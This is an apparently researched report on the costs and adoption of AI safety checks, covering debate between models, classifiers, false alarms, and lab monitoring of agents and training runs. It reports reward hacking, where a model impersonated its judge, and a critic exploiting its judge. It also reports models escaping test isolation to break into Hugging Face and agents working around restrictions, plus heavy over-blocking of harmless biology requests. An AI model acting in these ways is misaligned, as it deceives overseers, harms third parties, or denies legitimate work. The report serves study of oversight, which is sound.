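| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0 points, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

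Every debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so a critic could catch mistakes even though it was a copy of the proposer. But debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, because it mostly summarized the critic's opinion.

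Five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule, and the three pairs that benefited were also the most capable. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), an update by the same researchers, adds mathematics problems and describes the condition as a minimum level of judge ability.

The critic's first statement provided nearly all of the benefit. Removing the later rebuttals left the verdict unchanged in 94% to 99% of cases. One critique costs about a third as much as a full three-round debate, so an operator checking a finished answer has little reason to pay for the rest of the debate.

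In the example from the cost table, adding a critic to an answer that an AI judge already checks costs about 3.3 cents. In the three successful pairings, debate lowered the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. If one answer in ten is wrong and the improvement carries over, the critic stops one more wrong answer for every 100 to 140 requests, and each one stopped costs roughly $3 to $5. That could be well worth it for code that handles payments, but few people would pay that much for everyday questions.

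Voting is an obvious alternative to debate, since the 12.1 cents for a cached debate would also buy eight independent answers. Kenton and colleagues cite an earlier finding that discussion among models was no better for reasoning than a majority vote over the same number of responses. A critic may still be better than a vote at catching mistakes that every answer shares.

### How far behind the judge can fall

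Debate helps little if the judge already knows as much as the debaters, but a judge that is too weak can't follow the argument. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what happens between these extremes, using Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess in which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven.

The researchers tested four games in which a weaker model tries to oversee a stronger one. They then calculated the success rate of oversight through a chain of models, in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the next overseer. With a total gap of 400 points, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, compared with 13.5% in a game of hidden identities, 10.0% in detecting backdoors in code and 9.4% in a simulated escape. All four rates fall further as the overseen model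 gets stronger.

Debate did best of the four, but it still failed almost half the time, which is too often for the main protection against a dangerous model. The results were more hopeful on a set of questions designed to test truthfulness, where better judges were more accurate and better debaters were no more successful at misleading them. However, the experiment assumed that the debaters would oppose each other, and two copies of a misaligned model might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

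A very weak judge may do better when the models collaborate instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step and try to reach a consensus. With one pair of models, this beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge, but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse for the two stronger ones. The stronger judges could apparently learn something from the debate that the weakest one couldn't.

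### Paying for debate once

All the experiments so far measured debate as a check on individual answers, but Irving and colleagues meant it mainly for training. In an early test of the training idea, Samuel Arnesen and colleagues rewarded debaters for winning. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, debate was the only method tested in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate.

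In August 2026, Google DeepMind published a larger test, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues). The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In ordinary training with an AI judge, the model earns a reward when the judge accepts its solution. In debate training, a critic first argues that the solution is wrong, and earns whatever share of the reward the solver doesn't get. The same model plays solver and critic. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

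Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or the critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher and stayed near that level.

| Training method | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with debate | 74.7% |
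| Correct answers as the reward | 77.3% |

The 2.1-point gain is small, although it closes 45% of the gap to training on correct answers. The stability is probably more valuable, because on tasks without known answers, a company can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

The critic also used tactics that could mislead the judge. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers limited them to at most 150 words. Even then, it used bold type and capital letters and raised trivial ambiguities. Kenton and colleagues describe separate work by Wells and colleagues on an easier set of problems, in which training made the solver more accurate but the critic increasingly exploited the judge. Debate training therefore seems promising but easy to get wrong, and nobody has shown that it works on questions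 without a verifiable answer, where companies need it most.

Rebuttals did little for finished answers but were useful in training when the judge was weak. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning and limited it to fewer than 50 words, it held up better with a critic than without one, and better still when the solver could reply to the critic.

Debate training costs more than ordinary training because half of each batch trains the critic and the model needs more steps to reach its peak. But a company pays that extra cost only once. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they would keep only the solver's first response after training, so each request would cost the same as a plain answer. If debate added $10 million to the cost of training, a company would recover that after about 107 million requests by not having to run a cached three-round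 debate on each one.

The trained model can still make mistakes, with no critic to catch them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that a company worried about misbehavior could train its models to debate, then occasionally run a full debate while they are in use. In the cached example, debating 1% of requests would add about 3% to the bill.

None of these studies describes debate being used in a commercial product or to train a released model. Google DeepMind's experiment comes closest, and its researchers call it an early step. Companies keep much of their training secret, so some may use debate without saying so.

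## Which costs remain when the compute is nearly free?

Lower token prices don't reduce a human judge's wages, and even the cheapest classifier has drawbacks that they don't reduce. It sometimes blocks people who are doing nothing wrong, and someone has to read its alerts. It can also make users wait, or require a company to store conversations that its customers want deleted. Lower token prices also help people trying to evade the classifier.

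### When the classifier stops harmless requests

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that flagged requests involving cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy Claude's abilities into a competing model. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback to Opus 4.8.

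The other sessions were concentrated in a few subjects. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis saw Fable fall back on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that Fable refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Biologists could hardly use the model, even though people doing other work, such as writing novels, might never have noticed the classifiers.

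Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, because a classifier with this "safety margin" misses fewer harmful ones. The margin also limits the damage from minor jailbreaks, since someone who gets only slightly past the classifier reaches requests that were unlikely to be dangerous. It was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

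The reasoning resembles a simple decision rule. If a request has a probability $p$ of being harmful, answering a harmful request does damage $H$ and blocking a harmless one does damage $B$, the operator should block when

$$pH > (1-p)B$$

If $H$ is a million times as large as $B$, the operator should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. This threshold doesn't depend on the cost of running the classifier. A more capable model raises $H$, so the margin should widen as models improve unless the classifier also gets better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

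In cybersecurity, Anthropic tries to let Fable debug programs, analyze logs and fix known flaws, but it blocks a large fraction of requests it calls low-risk dual use, such as testing common encryption protocols. Amazon researchers later got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities, which led to the model's temporary suspension. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new classifier. The classifier blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

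Anthropic at first blocked almost all use of Fable 5 for biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says the alternative was to delay the model's general release by weeks or months. Safe and dangerous biology are hard to separate because research on a cure can require dangerous materials. For example, scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom.

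An update in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, so most of the old fallbacks were unnecessary under the new rules. The update took people several weeks. They rewrote the classifier's constitution to allow harmless uses in more detail and asked a range of experts for comments before retraining the classifier. Anthropic says the new classifier still "generally" flags harmful and dual-use research, so it may protect somewhat less than the old one. Fable still fell back to another model, by then Opus 5, for questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

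Professionals can apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's verification programs, but someone has to check who they are. Staff time was also a large part of the original cost. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving people from other teams.

Cheap inference can make false positives more disruptive, because it encourages people to give models longer tasks. If each step independently has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, about the refusal rate of Anthropic's probe cascade on ordinary traffic, a 100-step task has a 5% chance of at least one, and a 1,000-step task has a 39% chance. False alarms actually cluster in certain subjects, so most long tasks will have a lower risk and some a much higher one. The classifiers also check files, search results and everything else the model reads,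 as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains, so a document the user has never opened can trigger a fallback. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task because of harmless requests.

### Why hiding a safeguard backfired

Fable 5 launched with one safeguard that users couldn't see. When Anthropic's system detected work on frontier language models, such as designing the infrastructure to train them, it made Fable less effective by altering the prompt, the model's internal activations or a small part of its weights. Anthropic said it did this because Fable could speed up other developers whose safeguards might not match their models' abilities.

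Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations, but the backlash was much wider. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes critics including open-model researchers, a former White House adviser and a former Anthropic employee. They objected to the secrecy and to the restriction itself, since Anthropic could still use its best model for the same research.

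*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) gives the best argument for secrecy. A visible block tells an attacker that an attempt has failed, which helps with the next one, whereas a slightly worse answer reveals little. But honest users lose the same information. They can't report a false alarm they don't know about, so Anthropic would have had less evidence for correcting its classifier and less pressure to do so. The essay also says that the writer's friends in AI safety couldn't tell whether the safeguard applied to their research and became very reluctant to use Fable. A limit on 0.03% of traffic therefore made the model less useful to many people whose requests it might never have affected.

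Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible within two days of the launch, while warning that users might see more false positives as it refined its classifiers. One commenter on the essay soon lost access to Fable while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The fallback model's work was so good that the commenter wouldn't have noticed the change without the message, which suggests that a visible fallback can cause little disruption for some tasks. The secrecy seems to have damaged trust more than it could have improved protection, especially as Anthropic was already using visible fallbacks for biological weapons and cyberattacks, where a successful attack could do more harm.

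### Who pays for a blocked request?

A blocked request still uses compute. In June, Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* said that developers wouldn't be charged for a request blocked before the model produced any output. The request also wouldn't count against their rate limits, which cap usage over a given period.

Anthropic began charging for some of these blocks in September. The current version of *Refusals and fallback* lists three billed categories: biology, the development of frontier language models, and attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. Blocks for cybersecurity and general harms are still free if they come before any output. All blocked requests now count against rate limits. If a classifier stops an answer partway, the customer pays for the input and any output already written.

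Anthropic says it charges for requests its classifier stops to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it chose the categories where it measures few false positives. This is a sensible way to divide the cost, because the fee falls mostly on people the classifier was right to stop. But an honest customer who triggers a false alarm in biology also pays. At Claude Fable 5.2 prices, reading the 8,000-token prompt of an ordinary request costs 6.4 cents, and the fallback model's answer costs extra. The classifier's own compute, at 1% of the request, would cost about 0.1 cents.

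Switching models adds another expense, because the fallback model can't use Fable's KV cache and has to process the conversation again. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund that covers this extra cost for customers. For about an hour after a conversation falls back, the API also sends later requests straight to the fallback model, so the customer doesn't keep paying for attempts that would probably fail.

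### A million false alarms a day

Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, of which one in 100,000 is harmful. A classifier catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches 800 of the 1,000 harmful conversations, but it also flags about a million harmless ones. If $\pi$ is the share of conversations that are harmful, $r$ the share of those that the classifier catches and $f$ its false positive rate, the share of flags that are real is

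$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Here, about 0.08% of flags, or one in 1,250, are real cases. A reviewer who spent three minutes on each flag would read for more than 60 hours, on average, between real cases, and would probably stop paying attention long before that.

Reading every flag would take 50,000 hours a day, the work of more than 6,000 people. At $35 an hour, the rate Khan and colleagues paid their debate judges, that would cost $1.75 million a day. If each conversation consists of one ordinary request, serving all 100 million at Fable 5.2 prices costs $10.4 million, so human review adds 17%. As tokens get cheaper, human review becomes a larger share of safety costs. If token prices fall tenfold, serving costs $1.04 million and the same review adds 168%.

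The false positive rate would have to be about one in 125,000 for half the flags to be real. A single classifier that strict would probably miss most of the harmful conversations, so operators add more automated stages. The table assumes each later stage keeps 90% of the real cases it receives and 1% of the false alarms.

| After | Real cases | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
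| First stage | 800 | 1,000,000 | 0.08% |
| Second stage | 720 | 10,000 | 6.7% |
| Third stage | 648 | 100 | 87% |

Five people could read the remaining 748 flags in a working day. If the later stages use a reasoning checker as expensive as Fable 5.2, at 11.2 cents per conversation, they cost about $113,000 a day, or 1.1% of the serving bill. That is much less than $1.75 million, and it falls with token prices. Cheap inference helps here because it reduces how much people have to read, though it can't make their reading cheaper.

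The extra stages raise the number of missed cases from 200 to 352 a day. The table also underestimates how many false alarms reach reviewers, because some harmless questions, such as a toxicologist's, may look suspicious to every model that reads them. If 1% of the first stage's false alarms are like this and are flagged again at every later stage, about 10,000 reach reviewers each day, enough to occupy more than 60 people. Grouping flags by account, as Anthropic does each night for self-assessment, helps with isolated mistakes but not with the toxicologist, whose questions will be flagged repeatedly.

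### Waiting for the check

An operator can check an answer as the user reads it, hold it back until the check is done, or review it later. If the guarded model writes 50 tokens a second, holding back a 1,000-token answer means the user sees nothing for 20 seconds. If a reasoning checker then writes another 1,000 tokens at the same speed, the wait doubles to 40 seconds. With a fast checker, releasing the answer in checked blocks of 50 tokens would delay it by only about a second.

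Anthropic's classifiers check answers as they stream. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that when a classifier intervenes, the stream ends with a marker for the developer's software. Users don't have to wait for the check to finish, but they may read part of a harmful answer before the classifier stops it. Anthropic tells developers to discard the unfinished text, but an attacker will keep it.

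A fallback can also delay the answer. If the classifier blocks a request before Fable has written anything, the user has to wait through the failed attempt before seeing the first word. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published measurements of this delay, or of the delay its classifiers add to ordinary answers. Users probably notice less of the delay when a model reasons before it answers, since a classifier can check the prompt while they are already waiting.

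Cheaper inference won't necessarily make safety checks faster, because processing requests in large batches lowers the price per token but makes each user wait longer. An operator that wants faster checks may have to pay more.

Reviewing afterward avoids the wait, but it is less suitable for an agent that can delete files or send money, because the harm may be done before anyone reads the report. The agent should wait for a verdict before taking actions like these, and a delay of a few seconds hardly matters in a task that takes an hour.

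### Customers whose data nobody may keep

Reviewing a conversation later requires a record of it. Many banks, hospitals and law firms use AI models under zero data retention, meaning the provider deletes each prompt and answer after processing them. Classifiers can still check each request as it passes through, but the provider can't compare it with earlier ones.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each piece of activity alone is no longer enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, and each piece may look harmless. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) likewise states that some serious risks may show up only across several interactions. Keeping data also helps a company find its classifiers' mistakes.

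When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it therefore began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. According to Anthropic, the change affected only organizations with zero data retention, since the company already kept conversations from its consumer plans. Many regulated companies found it hard to use the model on those terms. In September, Anthropic announced a system designed with more than 100 customers, and it allowed eligible organizations to use Fable without retention until the system was ready. During that period, Anthropic presumably had little chance of noticing misuse spread over several sessions on these customers' accounts.

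The system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works. The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems read the conversations and look for patterns across requests, such as signs of a cyberattack or an agent doing things its user didn't intend. When they find something, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers, for the customer's security team. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider can't read the conversations.

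Anthropic doesn't charge for the monitoring, but the customer pays its cloud provider to store and move the data. The customer also takes over the human review, so it now pays for the reviewers' time, and that cost is no smaller than before. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm's security team now has to staff the queue of alerts. Many customers wanted to do the review themselves because the law may restrict who can see a client's legal papers or reports about a drug's safety, and their own employees already have clearance.

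OpenAI previewed a similar system in August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the customer can keep the data or let OpenAI store it with encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI receives only a narrowly defined safety signal.

Anthropic's arrangement seems well suited to stolen passwords and misbehaving agents, where the customer is the victim and wants to know. It is weaker if the customer is misusing the model, because the alert goes to the people responsible. Anthropic offers it only to eligible organizations, which should reduce that risk. The company also can't train its classifiers on these conversations, so it can't directly use false alarms at a bank or a hospital to make the classifiers more accurate.

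### What cheap tokens do for attackers

Lower prices let an attacker try more often. If each attempt independently has a one-in-100,000 chance (a made-up figure) of getting past the safeguards, an attacker who spends $1,000 at 10 cents per attempt can try 10,000 times and has about a 10% chance of success. At 1 cent per attempt, the attacker can try 100,000 times for the same money and has a 63% chance.

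Tokens may be the smaller part of an attacker's costs, however. Testers of Anthropic's cheapest classifier system made about 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours. If each attempt cost as much as an ordinary Fable 5.2 request and each hour of work cost $35, the tokens would cost about $21,000 and the labor about $61,000. A tenfold fall in token prices would cut the total by only 23%. The saving would be much larger if AI agents could do the testers' work, because most of the labor cost would then fall with token prices.

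Account bans affect how many attempts an attacker can afford more than token prices do. Suppose the operator bans an account after 20 flagged attempts, and a new account costs the attacker $20 in money and effort. Each attempt then costs an extra $1. With $1,000, the attacker can try about 910 times when tokens cost 10 cents per attempt and 990 times when they cost 1 cent. The chance of success is about 1% either way. Rate limits have a similar effect because they cap daily attempts however little each one costs. Anthropic's decision to count blocked requests toward those limits probably matters more to a determined attacker than its decision to bill for some of those requests.

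False positives limit how strict these measures can be. If the classifier wrongly flags 3% of a security engineer's 1,000 legitimate monthly requests, a ban after 20 flags would remove that engineer within the month. An operator with a wide safety margin therefore has to be more lenient about bans or have a person review each case first. Bans are also less effective against an attacker using a stolen account, because the attacker pays for neither the account nor the tokens. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards looks for signs of such theft for this reason.

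Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that accounts for the attacker's effort. The scale scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that needs skilled prompting and many retries counts as less severe. Cheap inference could make such scores outdated, because needing a thousand retries is much less of an obstacle when an agent can do them for a few dollars.

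The score for going beyond existing tools can instead fall over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model find a famous software flaw from 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before anyone knew about the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects it. As other models become more capable, more jailbreaks of Fable will score lower on this measure, even though the attackers will be no less dangerous.

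In a recent case, Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a rival Chinese model, could also identify the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. If an attacker can download a sufficiently capable open-weight model and run it on rented chips, there is no account to ban and no rate limit, and every fall in the price of compute helps the attacker. Bans and rate limits can still restrict access to an ability as long as only the best closed models have it.

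## What have the laboratories adopted, and did price decide it?

As long as the strongest models are closed, the companies that run them decide which safety checks to use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all check public traffic, and since the summer of 2026 OpenAI has also run a much heavier system on its own agents and training runs. The price of compute helps explain how the companies designed these checks, but it does little to explain when they introduced them, because the biggest expansions came within weeks of an accident, an alarming test result or government action.

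### What is in use

| Laboratory | Technique | Where it runs | Published overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Constitutional Classifiers | Public traffic | 23.7% for the 2025 design, about 1% for the 2026 design |
| Anthropic | Self-assessment by Claude | Public traffic, in the background | Under 2% |
| Anthropic | Automated scan, then review by Claude | Past transcripts, after the 2026 incidents | Not published |
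| OpenAI | Topic filters, then Safety Reasoner | Public traffic | Up to 16% of total compute in some launches |
| OpenAI | Review by its strongest reasoning model | Internal coding agents, from March 2026 | Not published |
| OpenAI | Probes, then reviewing and investigating models | Internal agents, training runs and evaluations | About 20% in August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Activation probes | Public traffic | Under 0.01% of the cost of a check by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
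| Meta | Llama Guard and Prompt Guard | Wherever a developer installs them | Depends on the developer |
| Alibaba | Qwen3Guard | Wherever a developer installs it | Depends on the developer |

Anthropic's 1% is a share of the compute that serves the public, while OpenAI's 20% applies only to the internal work it considers riskiest. If such work made up a tenth of a company's inference, a 20% overhead on it would add 2% to the total inference bill.

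Meta and Alibaba publish checkers for others to run. The developer of an open-weight model can recommend a checker but can't make anyone use it, so the decision and the cost pass to whoever hosts the model. The same applies to Moonshot's Kimi models. These companies can still check the traffic on their own apps, as can xAI, so a missing row doesn't mean a company has no checks.

None of the systems in the table generates several answers and keeps the best (best-of-n), takes a vote or runs a debate, though a company could be doing so without having described it. The uses of best-of-n and debate that developers have described are in training. Meta trained Llama 2 on best-of-n answers, and Google DeepMind has tested debate as a training method. This is consistent with cost mattering, because these methods multiply the cost of an answer by the same factor however cheap tokens become.

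### From coding agents to training runs

In March 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its strongest reasoning model was reviewing 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misbehavior. The reviewer, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, received everything the coding agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought. Serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. OpenAI also had several monitors, some of them older models, review each session. Most of the remaining 0.1% came from custom or local setups that the system didn't reach yet, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have excluded that traffic to save compute.

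The reviews found agents that tried to upload files to the public internet and agents that were too quick to work around restrictions to finish a user's task. At that point, OpenAI had found no sabotage or scheming.

A made-up session illustrates the cost of such a review. An agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code and takes 50 steps, writing 500 tokens at each step and receiving 1,500 tokens of results between steps. At Claude Fable 5.2 prices, the session costs about $2.24, of which $1.00 is for writing, 67 cents for reading new text and 57 cents for rereading old text from the KV cache. At the same prices, a reviewer costs 95 cents to read the finished transcript once and write 2,000 tokens of reasoning, an overhead of 42%. A second full-price review would double the overhead.

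Few companies would accept such an overhead on all their public traffic. But OpenAI's internal coding traffic is presumably a small part of its total, so the company could afford to review it thoroughly without waiting for prices to fall.

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased one. It had reduced their safeguards so that the test would show what they could do. The models escaped from their isolated environment, compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), the models had treated the company as a possible source of models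 and data for completing the test.

No monitor like the one on OpenAI's coding agents was running during the test. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the breach, in which the company concludes that the monitoring it deployed later "would have caught the initial relevant activity" and alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. That judgment may be too generous, because OpenAI made it in hindsight about an incident its engineers had studied closely. But the warning could have come many hours later and still left time to stop the test.

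The physicist Barak Shoshany cited the incident as proof that containment and monitoring don't work. Henry objects that OpenAI's monitoring can't have failed if it wasn't running. He seems right, although the containment did fail. The incident matters to the question of price because OpenAI already had a monitor it could afford to run on almost all its coding agents, but hadn't extended it to a test of hacking ability.

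OpenAI had a second cause for alarm on August 7, when it got the results of internal tests of Astra, another unreleased model. The company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its safety policy. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help.

Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and was introducing a new monitoring system. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*, reports that the company aimed to produce an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious behavior. If staff couldn't conclusively rule out malice in the next 30 minutes, they had to pause the work.

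The new system's overhead was about 20% of the inference it monitored. Deutscher describes two stages of activation classifiers, the second more advanced, but such classifiers normally add almost no compute. OpenAI's announcement has a section headed "Expanding chain-of-thought monitoring," so most of the 20% probably goes to language models that read the agents' reasoning. If every session were like the made-up one above, 20% would cover full-price reviews of a little under half of them.

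By October the monitoring had four automated layers, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Activation probes screen the activity, and a model-based reviewer reads what they flag, along with a random 5% of what they don't. An investigative agent follows up, then a further automated investigation is run, and people respond to the cases that remain. The system covers every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. METR tested the monitoring that OpenAI was using in July and found that reinforcement learning runs weren't monitored when its testing began.

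The random sample is a sensible use of compute. If a review costs 42% as much as the session, reviewing 5% of sessions adds about 2% to the total cost. OpenAI can use the results to estimate how many incidents the probes miss. If the probes miss 60 incidents and the reviewer recognizes every incident it reads, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one. With 10 missed incidents the chance is 40%, so the sample is better for measuring common failures than for catching rare ones.

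So OpenAI had put its expensive reviewer behind a cheap first stage, as Anthropic did for public traffic. Models make huge numbers of practice attempts during reinforcement learning, so having the strongest model read them all would presumably have cost far more than having it read the coding agents' sessions.

Some of the later safeguards use hardly any inference. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out measures for research, internal deployment and public release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection, and training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. Research systems stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second would produce about 1,750 tokens in that time, compared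 with 180,000 in the hour that the August rules allowed for an alert and a decision. The 35 seconds start only after a person or program has noticed the problem.

Anthropic also expanded its internal review after learning of an accident in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests. It searched 481 million past transcripts for similar cases. This offline monitoring could find incidents only after they had happened. On public traffic, Anthropic combines offline monitoring through self-assessment with classifiers that can block an answer. Unlike OpenAI, it did not pause training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that Anthropic saw no need to slow down.

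### Was compute the obstacle?

Price seems to have decided what the laboratories adopted. Anthropic first put its classifiers on a public model only after redesigning a prototype that used too much compute. Google's choice of a probe over the more accurate Flash and OpenAI's use of topic filters also suggest this.

Even so, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with classifiers in May 2025, eight months before it published the design that adds only about 1% to compute. By the fall of 2025, OpenAI had also used up to 16% of total compute on Safety Reasoner in some launches.

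Price is an even weaker explanation for the monitoring that OpenAI announced in August 2026, four weeks after it disclosed the Hugging Face breach. If the price of a given ability falls 13-fold a year, it falls about 18% in four weeks. That drop is unlikely to have made an unaffordable system affordable, and chips were scarce at the time.

OpenAI's published overheads also show no sign of shrinking. The 16% of total compute it reported corresponds to an overhead of about 19%, and the system it announced ten months later had an overhead of about 20%. At the 13-fold annual rate, the price of a given ability would have fallen more than eightfold in that time. The two systems do different jobs, and two figures can't establish a trend, but they are consistent with the case in which the checker has to keep up with the guarded model.

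The pause probably reduced OpenAI's output more than the monitoring did at first. With a fixed number of chips, a 20% overhead reduces the monitored work by a sixth, so stopping the work completely for two weeks loses as much output as running the monitor for 12 weeks. This overstates the loss, because Constantin reports that OpenAI ran smaller training jobs and evaluations in the meantime. Still, OpenAI was willing to delay its newest models, so it probably wasn't choosing its safeguards mainly by the price of tokens.

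OpenAI says it won't bill customers for the monitoring, according to Constantin. Deutscher thinks the overhead could lead to higher prices in the long term. Both could be true, since a company can leave a cost off the bill and still factor it into its prices.

### Who puts up with the false alarms?

False alarms were the other reason Anthropic's first prototype was impractical. They may also be part of the reason the Opus 4 classifiers initially blocked only help with biological weapons. But Anthropic later launched Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology, which suggests the company will accept many false alarms when it considers the danger great enough.

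Internal monitoring can be stricter because the people it interrupts work for the company. OpenAI's August rule required staff to pause suspicious work unless they could conclusively show that it was harmless. A company that treated paying customers this way would lose many of them. OpenAI may have been able to introduce such aggressive monitoring so quickly because false alarms interrupted its staff rather than its customers.

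In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who saw it as a good sign for safety that the company had taken a popular internal system offline for more testing, even though this slowed research inside the company. Thezvi argues that it is bad news if a step like this counts as good news. The slowdown the employee described doesn't appear in any figure for compute overhead.

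### What OpenAI gave as its reasons

OpenAI attributes the August measures to specific events. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* begins with the Hugging Face incident and the Astra results, which "underscored the growing risks" of more capable systems. ABC News quotes the company's reason for acting before release: "Our standards for monitoring, alignment, and security must stay ahead of those risks." The company wrote that it had temporarily slowed scaling to meet those standards.

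OpenAI's stated reasons can't settle on their own whether price decided its response, because a company that has just let its models break into another firm's systems has an obvious interest in describing its response as a matter of principle. But those reasons agree with the timing, and OpenAI could easily have mentioned cheaper inference if that had made the difference.

Competition may have held the spending back before the incident. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the whole field would need shared safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime." A laboratory that spends 20% extra on monitored work is at a disadvantage if its rivals don't, and cheaper tokens don't remove that disadvantage if they get cheaper for everyone.

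In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI has also called on governments to require developers and model hosts to secure the systems they control. If monitoring became a condition for training, a company would weigh its cost against the value of the whole training run. A 20% overhead might then seem cheap even if token prices never fell again.

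### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Government pressure had the most direct effect on Claude Fable 5. Soon after its launch in June 2026, Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The government then imposed export controls on Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Mythos 5. The models returned in July with a new classifier.

Anthropic had only a weak technical reason to build that classifier, since it found in its own tests that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It may have wanted a wider safety margin anyway, but more likely it needed a visible remedy to get its best model back on the market.

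The cost of running the classifier can hardly have affected that decision. A week without sales costs a product about 2% of its annual revenue. A classifier that adds 1% to serving costs takes at most 1% of annual revenue, as long as serving the model doesn't cost more than it earns. Anthropic could have paid for a check many times as expensive and still lost less money than it would have in a long suspension.

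Government pressure of this kind may not produce the most useful check, because it rewards a company for stopping the particular technique that caused the alarm, even if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

### Legal duties and the companies' own rules

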